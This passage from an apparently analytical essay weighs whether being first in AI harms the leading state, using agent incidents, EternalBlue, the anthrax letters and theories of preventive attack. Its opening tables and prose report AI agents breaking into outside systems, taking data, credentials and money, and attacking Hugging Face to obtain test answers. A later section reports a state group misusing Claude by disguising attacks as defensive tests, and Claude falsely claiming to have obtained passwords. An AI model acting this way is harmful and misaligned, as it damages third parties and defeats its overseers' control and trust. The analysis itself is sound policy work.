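| May–July | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI | United States | Outage, loss of exclusive control over a research cluster | OpenAI |
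| June | OpenAI (US) | Medicare statistics portal | Australia | Non-public files opened | OpenAI |
| June | OpenAI (US) | An organisation | Unknown | Internal system changed, 147,451 rows taken | OpenAI |
| June | OpenAI (US) | A government website | Unknown | Hospital data taken | OpenAI |
| June | OpenAI (US) | Owner of a cryptocurrency wallet | Unknown | Money spent | OpenAI |
| July | OpenAI (US) | Hugging Face | United States | Credentials and private data taken | Hugging Face |
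| July | OpenAI (US) | A customer of the cloud company Modal | Unknown | Application entered | Unknown |
| By August | Meta (US) | A company | Unknown | Internal systems changed | Unknown |
| Unknown | Google (US) | At least one organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The hospital data may have come from an Australian site. If so, Australia would have two rows, or one if that site was the Medicare portal.

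The next table gives the totals and adds the lesser incidents: failed attacks, unwanted posts and forms, and unrequested visits to public pages. Some attributions to OpenAI in the right-hand column are tentative.

| Country | Break-ins | Lesser incidents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 5 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 13 | 28 |

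The United States could account for anywhere from 2 to 12 of the 13 victims (15 to 92 per cent), depending on how many of the unidentified victims of break-ins were American. One of the two known American victims is OpenAI itself.

### Missing cases

Most of the victims are probably missing from the table. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, but the table includes only six of OpenAI's outside victims. Some of the other notices may concern minor incidents. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited at least 80 cyber incidents when he sued OpenAI on 16 November, most of which had not been public before, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data in October, so the number could grow.

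The cases that became public are a biased sample. American laboratories have the most capable agents, test them heavily and publish more about what goes wrong. The developer was the first to notice in nine of the ten break-ins where this is known. A company that never searches its records would therefore have almost nothing to report, however badly its agents behaved. Even Anthropic, which did search, overlooked a break-in for seven months.

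A company can also look more dangerous than its rivals because it publishes more about its models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or notice.

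For the same reason, Chinese developers' absence from the table is weak evidence that their agents are safer. The developers may have had fewer accidents because their models are less capable, or they may have looked for accidents less carefully or published less about them. A British test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 is one of the few outside checks.

Public reports often leave out the details needed to count incidents by country. The company Manifold Security has compiled 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median delay before disclosure was 70 days and that only 12 per cent of the disclosures gave the exact model and version.

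The table omits some attacks because nobody has publicly identified the AI's developer. Spain's data protection authority received its first report of a breach by an autonomous agent, which changed personal records and accessed invoices at a Spanish company. In December, the American AI company Perplexity blocked an agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained credentials from two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Somebody may have launched these attacks on purpose.

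AI incidents can also harm a developer's customers. The AI Incident Database lists reports that agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory and wiped a software engineer's production database. Such accidents can happen wherever people use the product.

### Why borders mattered little

The agents attacked systems that were within reach and seemed useful for their task. They attacked Hugging Face on the chance that it held the answers to their test, not because it was American. Agents running the same test at a Chinese laboratory could have had the same reason to attack it. Mythos 5's malware ran on whichever machines happened to install it, and the model had no information that the security company existed.

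Many of the services that software developers around the world rely on are American, so stray agents from any country would often end up on American servers. A high American share of victims is therefore less informative than it would be for fallout. Even if all ten unidentified victims were American, they might have been just as exposed had the leading laboratories been in China.

The timing reading fits the incidents best of the three. All the known agents came from the leading state, and OpenAI's own network was among the first systems they disrupted. But agents had entered the Australian portal by June, only weeks after OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission in late May. The victim in Anthropic's January incident was affected even earlier and could be in any country. Being behind in AI therefore gave other countries very little extra time before agents could reach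 their systems.

It remains undecided whether the United States bore the largest share of the harm. One point in favour is that in early October OpenAI still considered Hugging Face the most severe case it had found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). American companies also bore the burden of the investigations and pauses in training that followed, which a list of victims leaves out. Any penalty OpenAI paid to the state in the California lawsuit would not add to the American total, because the money would stay within the United States. But this evidence does not show what the ten unidentified victims lost, or how many other victims there were abroad.

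These incidents offer little support for the net reading. A United States in second place would have avoided some of the work of investigating its own agents, but the leading country's agents could still have reached its companies and government websites. It might also have had to wait, as Australia did, for a foreign company to tell it what had happened. American laboratories had the transcripts, and Anthropic could start searching its own within two days of OpenAI's announcement. The known damage was modest, so even a small commercial or defensive benefit from leading could outweigh it.

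## Theft, leaks and dependence

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them. A developer loses that option once somebody else has a copy of the model. Some strategists think this is how a dangerous capability ends up harming the state that built it. Spies, leakers or imitators get hold of it, or the developer publishes it. The new owners then look for targets, and the first developer's society is an attractive one because it relies most on the technology.

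Without the point about reliance, a stolen capability would threaten everyone, and its maker no more than anyone else.

### Schneider's paradox

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, argued in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) that digital technology had made the American military both extraordinarily capable and extraordinarily vulnerable, for the same reasons. She calls this the capability/vulnerability paradox.

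Schneider sorts states by how much their armed forces rely on networks. A digitally independent state, such as Cuba, fights with analogue equipment. A digitally enabled state uses networks to fight better but can manage without them. A digitally dependent state has given up the means of fighting without them. Few states, if any, had gone that far in 2016, but she thought the United States, Britain and increasingly China were heading that way. She sets out the possible combinations in a grid:

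| Capability | High vulnerability | Low vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| High | Digitally dependent: most capable, most likely to stumble into war | Not possible with current technology |
| Medium | Digitally enabled | Digitally enabled: most stable, the best case |
| Low | Digitally incompetent | Digitally independent: least likely to win, least likely to stumble into war |

One of her examples is the radar that guides an anti-aircraft missile. Operators of the old analogue version need a lot of training and can handle few targets. A digital upgrade to the SA-3, a Soviet-designed missile, raised its advertised chance of hitting a target from 50 per cent to between 72 and 99 per cent. But the upgrade also lets attackers in through the network, the software and any hardware from outside suppliers. Operators who have only used the automated system may not notice that somebody has tampered with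 it.

The American F-35 fighter has the same problem on a larger scale. Its maintenance depends on a networked system that tracks the condition of every aircraft, and a US Navy team hacked into that system without anyone noticing. A real attacker who did this could ground a whole fleet.

Schneider thinks a state cannot combine high capability with low vulnerability because attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Connecting more weapons adds targets faster than defenders can protect them. A fault in the network also affects every weapon that uses it.

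In a crisis, this gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker state knows it will probably lose unless it disables the stronger state's networks at the start. The stronger state knows it cannot fight well without those networks, so it is tempted to destroy the weaker state's weapons before they can do any damage. Schneider recommends keeping manual backups, training troops to fight without networks and avoiding campaign plans that depend on them. She admits this is expensive and makes forces somewhat less effective. Her example is the American nuclear command systems that still ran on floppy disks in 2016, which made them inefficient but hard to hack.

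The paradox is about dependence, and a state can depend heavily on a technology it did not invent, as Schneider's own historical cases show. Japan had not invented the oil-burning engines its navy relied on, but it attacked Pearl Harbor partly because an American oil embargo threatened to leave that navy without fuel. Syria had upgraded its air defences, though it was not the first state to build such systems, and they did not respond when Israeli aircraft flew into the country in 2007, perhaps because of a cyber attack.

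Schneider revised the argument in a 2019 article. She attributes the danger to dependence on a capability combined with adversaries' ability to exploit its weaknesses. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, Schneider expects crises to be least stable when states rely on centralised information systems, and more stable when their networks are diffuse enough to survive an attack. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on design, which a first developer can change. Later research casts some doubt on the role of fear. The wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggest that confidence, perhaps misplaced, also contributes to escalation.

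AI could make dependence more dangerous. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, Schneider warned that attackers will have more opportunities to manipulate data as intelligence and surveillance networks become entangled with AI. But the country that uses AI most may not be the one that built the best model. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic worries that China might adopt AI faster and more widely than the United States, even with slightly weaker models. If so, Schneider's argument implies that China would become more vulnerable than the United States, despite coming second.

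### EternalBlue

The standard example of a capability that escaped its maker's control is EternalBlue, code that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run programs on another machine without anyone there clicking on anything. Most accounts say the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it, though CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, says only that the NSA "possibly" did. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017.

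Other states soon used it. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, struck in May and infected hundreds of thousands of computers, according to Softpedia. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the losses at about $4 billion. The best-known victim was Britain's National Health Service, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, said the infection rate had been lower in the United States than in many parts of the world.

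NotPetya followed in June and did more damage with fewer infections. The American and British governments say Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine. The $10 billion damage estimate mentioned earlier came from the White House. Fortune (2018) reports that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had also been infected.

By number of infections, the United States was not the main victim. Microsoft (2017) saw the first infections in Ukraine, on more than 12,500 machines, and then found others in 64 more countries. It later estimated that Ukraine had over 70 per cent of about 20,000 infected devices. Fortune (2017) reported that the antivirus company ESET put Ukraine's share at 80 per cent among its own customers. On either figure, all other countries together, including the United States, had less than 30 per cent of the infections.

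But these counts miss a lot. The shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers, so it alone may have replaced more machines than Microsoft counted worldwide. Large companies also lost far more money per infection than a small Ukrainian business would have. These are some of the largest reported losses:

| Company | Headquarters | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $870 million |
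| FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT Express | United States | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | France | $384 million |
| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million |
| Mondelēz | United States | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | United Kingdom | $129 million |
| Nuance | United States | $68 million |

American companies account for 65 per cent of the $2.3 billion in this table, or 48 per cent without FedEx, whose losses arose in Europe. One Ukrainian estimate put Ukraine's loss at just over $400 million, less than half of Merck's. Some of the harm to Merck also affected the American public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* notes that the attack stopped production and forced the company to borrow HPV vaccine from the national emergency stockpile.

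The United States may therefore have lost more money than any other country, but the figures cannot prove it because about $7.7 billion of the White House's total is not assigned to any country. Some of the unidentified victims may be American. OODA Loop's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms* reports that at least two other companies may have suffered more than Maersk. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption also spread to the victims' customers, amplifying the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most, wherever they were.

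Relative to the size of its economy, Ukraine lost at least seven times as much as the United States. Its loss of $400 million was roughly 0.36 per cent of its 2017 output of about $112 billion. Even if the United States had suffered the entire $10 billion, it would have lost about 0.05 per cent of its output.

Neither country suffered because it was especially dependent on computers. Maersk's security chief said NotPetya had hit every company doing business in Ukraine, because the attackers had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Most of the infected machines in Microsoft's data ran Windows 7, and none ran Windows 10. People use Windows all over the world, so the weaknesses of this American product are not confined to the United States.

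It is also unclear how much of the damage resulted from the NSA's work. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) explains that NotPetya used EternalBlue on machines without the latest security update and stole passwords to get into others. The attackers could have done a lot of harm without EternalBlue.

### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 fit the simple claim much better. In September and October that year, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, all in the United States. Decontaminating the buildings cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

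The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Three years later, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not prove where the spores came from.

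If the FBI was right, the material hurt the country that had produced it because the thief already worked there. He could use an ordinary postbox and did not need to smuggle anything across a border. This differs from Schneider's mechanism because Americans did not depend on anthrax. They depended on the postal service, but so did people in most countries.

The letters show that a defensive programme can supply an attacker, but they are weaker evidence about the risks of being first. The laboratory was growing anthrax to test vaccines, more than thirty years after the United States stopped making biological weapons. Any country with such a laboratory, including a follower, runs the risk that one of its own scientists will misuse the anthrax.

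An AI laboratory also has insiders, but a stolen model is easier to move. An employee could copy one and send it to a buyer on another continent, who would have no particular reason to attack the country where the employee lived.

### Access without theft

Attackers may be able to use a model without stealing it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. The group opened accounts, divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests.

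Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details others would need to check its account.

This is the clearest case so far of a foreign state using an American AI capability in a spying campaign. It does not show that Americans suffered most, because Anthropic did not name the victims or count them by country. The company could detect the campaign and close the accounts because every request went through its servers. It could have done neither if the group had been running a stolen copy of the model.

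Rivals can also imitate a model through distillation, as described earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of these, roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

The number of exchanges does not show how much the imitators learned. In *2028*, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones because of talented researchers, loopholes in American export controls on chips, and distillation, but it does not say how much each contributes. The company also has an interest in the answer, since it sells the product that its rivals are imitating and supports tighter controls on chips. A laboratory that relied on distillation would tend to stay a little behind the leader, but so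 would one that was short of chips, so the size of the gap does not show how much distillation contributes.

Capabilities also spread through publication. Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, noted that the Chinese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee had based his model Yi on the architecture of LLaMA, which Meta had made available. They placed this at the benign end of China's long practice of acquiring foreign technology by legal and illegal means.

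A capability may lose its safeguards as it spreads. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. People can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. This makes followers' models attractive to criminals, including those in the follower's own country.

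### How long a lead lasts

Leads in AI are short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality. In May, Anthropic's estimate was "at least several months". Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. A Chinese model can match an American one on a standard test even if China has too few chips to run it on the same scale.

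Some of the evidence is also hidden. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good models it has not released. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, so a comparison based on open-weight models could make China look further behind than it is. Hannas and Chang told the Senate in 2023 that the United States could not judge how fast to go because it was not tracking its competitor properly.

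The argument about theft probably depends more on how soon anyone can download a comparable model than on how soon China has one. A foreign government may keep a stolen capability secret so it can continue using it, but criminals anywhere can use an open-weight model the day it is released. By Epoch's estimate, a developer that prevented every theft would gain only about four months before similar capabilities were freely available.

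A short lead also weakens the case that the first developer is unusually exposed. For a few months, that state may be the only one with anything worth stealing. After that, thieves can choose among several countries and may prefer the one with the weakest security.

### First use for defence

A first developer can repair a good deal of software during its head start. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers were able to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who later obtains a similar model will not find those bugs in up-to-date copies of Firefox.

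Being second could therefore be worse. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Hannas and Chang thought that letting China move first would be as dangerous for the United States as the problem of AI safety. Both arguments count against the net reading, since they imply that the United States would lose more as a follower. However, both assume that the rival would use what it finds to attack rather than share it. Firefox users in China got the same repairs as those in the United States, even though China had not built the model.

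EternalBlue shows that a government may choose not to use its head start for defence. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years and had told Microsoft about the underlying flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit. The agency could not let Microsoft fix the flaw while it still wanted to use it against other countries, so American computers stayed vulnerable too. Part of the harm therefore came from secrecy, which a first developer can avoid if it is willing to lose the exploit.

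Even when a developer uses its head start, patches take time to reach users. Microsoft released its patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the leak. Many organisations had still not installed it when WannaCry struck 59 days after its release, or when NotPetya struck after 105 days. A lead of four to seven months is only slightly longer. It may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but hospitals and factories often run old software that they cannot easily replace.

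More AI on both sides might eventually favour defenders. Grauer describes a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which investment in cyber capabilities helps attackers at first and defenders later. With modest effort, attackers can find flaws that defenders have missed, but once both sides search hard enough, defenders find and repair nearly all of them. The first developer could reach this safer stage early by using its lead to search its own systems thoroughly, and a follower could reach it by borrowing the same tools.

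The size of the defensive benefit is still uncertain. Axios notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, often more cheaply. Protecting a model from theft can also hinder defence, because fewer people can use it. One security researcher told Axios that he studies the leading models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. He worried that if American companies restrict access while Chinese models improve, defenders will have less warning.

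## Attack on the leading state by its rivals

A government that cannot catch up by stealing a rival's AI might sabotage or bomb the rival's AI projects instead. This would be a preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects its target to be stronger later. Unlike most accidents and leaks, such an attack would happen to the leader because it was ahead, so a high risk of attack would be a good reason to prefer second place.

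### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. The American political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fail. One of his answers, which Robert Powell developed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is that a state growing stronger may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

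In a simple version of the argument, war can occur when

fall in the follower's chance of winning × value at stake > total cost of the war to both sides

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. The follower has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 50 − 15 = 35 to it. Once the leader has finished its new AI system, the follower's chance will fall to 10 per cent. The leader could then expect 90 − 15 = 75 from a war and would not settle for less, which leaves the follower 25 at most. The follower does better by attacking now, because the shift in power is worth 40, more than the 30 that the war costs the two states together.

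Both sides lose by this. The leader also expects only 35 from a war today, so an equal and permanent division would give each of them 15 more than fighting. The trouble is the word "permanent". (The example assumes that the leader cannot hand over enough today to make up for what it will be able to take later.)

A more destructive war could make waiting the better choice for the follower. If each side lost 25 by fighting, attacking would be worth 25 to the follower, while waiting could be worth as much as 35. The follower also has less reason to attack if the attack might fail. If each side lost 15 and the strike had only an even chance of preserving today's balance, the follower could expect about 15 from attacking, less than the 25 it might get by waiting.

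A lead is most likely to provoke an attack when the coming shift in power is large and the attack would be effective and take few resources. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself help countries avoid this by making binding commitments. If it did, the leader could promise an equal division and the follower could believe it.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. The programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A month later, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued in reply that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The paper argues that racing is extremely dangerous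 if the assumptions of people who want to race are correct. It does not try to predict how AI will develop.

They identify two such assumptions. One is that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, military power would have to leap forward too quickly for rivals to keep pace, and the new system would have to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, care most about their own survival and know what superintelligence could do. A government that did not know this would have no reason to race.

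From these assumptions Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers: a war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

War is a danger because China and Russia rely on nuclear weapons to deter an American attack. If an American superintelligence could disable those weapons, both governments would rationally see its development as a threat to their survival. American advocates of racing to build it have given them grounds for this fear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

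A rival would have to attack before the system was finished. The rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon against data centres and chip factories, betting that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that non-nuclear options make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect milder retaliation. They also cite a war game in which players trailing the leader regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although players in a game risk much less than governments do.

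Protecting the project from spies may make an attack more likely. The leader loses much of its advantage if rivals can steal the technology, but rivals who cannot steal it have more reason to attack. Tight security probably also means gathering the work in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in one strike.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the state would have no reason to race either. The leader might keep its progress secret, but rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Or the rivals might think they had a good enough chance of winning without an attack, but then the race would be so close that the leader would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

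The last possibility seems closest to the present situation. A government that thinks it is only months behind may well prefer catching up to bombing data centres. A short lead would then protect the leader from attack but make the race more hurried.

Under these assumptions, loss of control would be both worse and more likely. An AI system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if nobody could control it. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They expect it to endanger all of humanity, so the risk is not specific to the first developer.

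The damage to liberal democracy would fall mainly on the developing state's own citizens. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over courts, legislators and the army as over foreign governments, making a coup far easier.

A state would have to survive all three dangers to win the race. With a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of surviving each, it would have only about an even chance of surviving all three.

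Even so, racing can look rational. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which the United States considers equally bad. It therefore goes ahead. The example leaves out the risk of attack. If building the system also brought a 15 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, and the dangers did not overlap, the total risk would be 25 per cent and holding back would be safer. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race.

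*The Manhattan Trap* argues that no state should race, not that a state should come second. On its assumptions, a follower that failed to stop the leader would be at the leader's mercy, which may be worse than being attacked. The paper therefore gives little support to the net reading.

The argument is also weaker against people who expect AI to bring a large but gradual advantage. They might want their country to lead for economic reasons, and rivals would then have less cause to attack it. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

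### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because neither side would survive.

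A rival could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation, which includes secretly corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, destroying the supply chain for AI chips. It suggests that this pattern may arise by default if sabotage is easy enough. It also says that states might sabotage a rival because they fear either that it will gain a strategic advantage or that it will build a system nobody can control. A leader could therefore face attack even if everyone believed its intentions were peaceful.

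Under mutual assured destruction, a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to strike first, to stop its rival from building something. The threat targets whoever is furthest ahead. If the threat works, nobody needs to carry it out, and the leader loses only the progress it would otherwise have made. *Against racing to AGI* favours deterrence partly because both sides would slow down instead of speeding up.

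Several critics have published objections, mainly about detection, red lines and escalation. They include David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group at the think tank RAND, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025).

To deter a bid for dominance, a state has to notice it in time. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no equivalent of missiles that a rival can count. Progress is hidden in datasets, private code and computing clusters. A state may therefore underestimate its rival and act too late, or overestimate it and start a conflict over a project that posed no threat.

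Red lines are hard to draw because a bid for dominance could look much like ordinary research. The obvious red line is AI that improves itself with little human help. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new AI systems, so developers may cross it gradually without anyone agreeing on when it happened. In his essay for the RAND volume, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from a threat to enforce agreed safety standards. If the standards were clear, a state would know what it must do to avoid an attack, but they would have to be negotiated first.

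Sabotage risks escalation because the victim might sabotage the attacker's projects in return, or respond with missiles if a cyberattack caused blackouts. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state can protect itself by hardening its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* takes this possibility more seriously and warns that better surveillance and cyber defences may make covert sabotage infeasible. Missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

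In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that a superpower in that position would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended. If they are right, the threat will exist despite the critics' objections, and those objections are reasons to expect that governments will sometimes carry it out by mistake.

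### What happened to nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test of whether rivals attack a leading state, because governments feared that states with the weapons would dominate the rest. The table shows what rivals did.

| Programme | Position | Preventive attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–1949 | First, with a monopoly | None |
| Soviet Union, 1940s | Second | None, though some people in the West proposed one |
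| China, 1960s | Fifth | None, though American officials considered one |
| Iraq, 1981 | No weapon yet | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | No weapon yet | Israel bombed a suspected reactor |
| Iran, from the late 2000s | No weapon | Stuxnet damaged centrifuges; Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in 2025 |

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss some attacks that were considered but never carried out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell contemplated using force against the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and the American government later thought about striking China's nuclear programme.

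Nobody attacked the leader during its nuclear monopoly, and all the strikes in the table fell on states decades behind. If being ahead made a state more likely to be attacked, we would expect the opposite. In the three-state example at the start, the loss from attack by rivals was twice as large for the first developer as for the follower. The nuclear record suggests that the follower's loss should be larger.

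The states with the strongest reason to fear a leader are often the least able to attack it, which helps explain why the Soviet Union did not attack the United States after 1945. It had no good way to reach American cities, and the United States could have answered an attack with atomic bombs. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and their attackers had stronger air forces, so the strikes on their nuclear programs carried fairly little risk for the attackers.

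Espionage also gave the Soviet Union an alternative to attacking. Its spies told it about the Manhattan Project during the war, when it was still an American ally, and it used what they found to build its own bomb. This fits Katzke and Futerman's view that rivals who can steal a technology have less need to attack. The project was secret from everyone else until 1945, so no other rival had a chance to strike before the first bomb was ready.

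AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap*, argues that the bomb gave the United States enormous influence, but that the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis escalating to nuclear war at between one in three and even. However, that danger arose after the Soviet Union had caught up, and it threatened both countries.

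The attacks on later programmes had mixed results. Iraq went on trying to build a bomb in secret after the 1981 strike, and Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme without stopping it. Rivals considering an attack on an AI project might expect only to delay it, but in a race measured in months even a short delay could change who comes first.

A few cases cannot settle the matter, and nuclear weapons never gave any state the kind of advantage Katzke and Futerman assume. In the late 1940s the United States had few bombs, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. A superintelligence that could disarm every rival at once would give those rivals a much stronger reason to attack. Unlike Iraq or Syria, the two leading AI powers could also do each other enormous damage.

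### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Fearon doubts that AI will ever give anyone such an advantage. In his essay for the RAND volume, he argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons first or by building an almost perfect defence. Neither seems likely to him, however intelligent the AI is.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at about the same time. Thousands of steps would need to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The defender could use decoys, or choose its movements at random so that no computer could predict them. Hacking the defender's command systems might work for a while, but the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

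A perfect defence is harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys could overwhelm the sensors that track them. Even if AI solved those problems, the enemy could smuggle a bomb into a city or release one from an underwater drone near a port.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though it has about 7 per cent of the United States' population and a minuscule economy compared with the American one. If China kept a similar ability to retaliate, an American lead in AI would not let the United States conquer China, however rich or well armed the lead made the country.

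In the earlier example, this would mean a smaller shift in power, with the follower's chance of winning falling, say, from 50 to 40 per cent. That shift would be worth 10, far less than the two sides' joint losses of 30 from fighting, so the follower would have no reason to attack. Nuclear retaliation would also greatly increase the losses from attacking the leader. Fearon therefore sees little reason for intensive racing or preventive strikes. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda.

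Rendall and colleagues are less reassured, arguing that people may be as poor at guessing how a superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent as gorillas would be at guessing how humans might defeat them. Fearon would presumably reply that some limits, such as the laws of physics, apply to any intelligence. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but he considers such an AI fanciful.

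A government might also attack because of a false belief. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American system was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons, they might attack even if they were wrong, as Fearon thinks they would be. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but that fear of one could make an intense crisis more dangerous.

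Rivals may underestimate the threat from a leading state's AI as often as they overestimate it. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Leaders won't start a war to prevent something they don't believe in. Clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could quickly change their minds.

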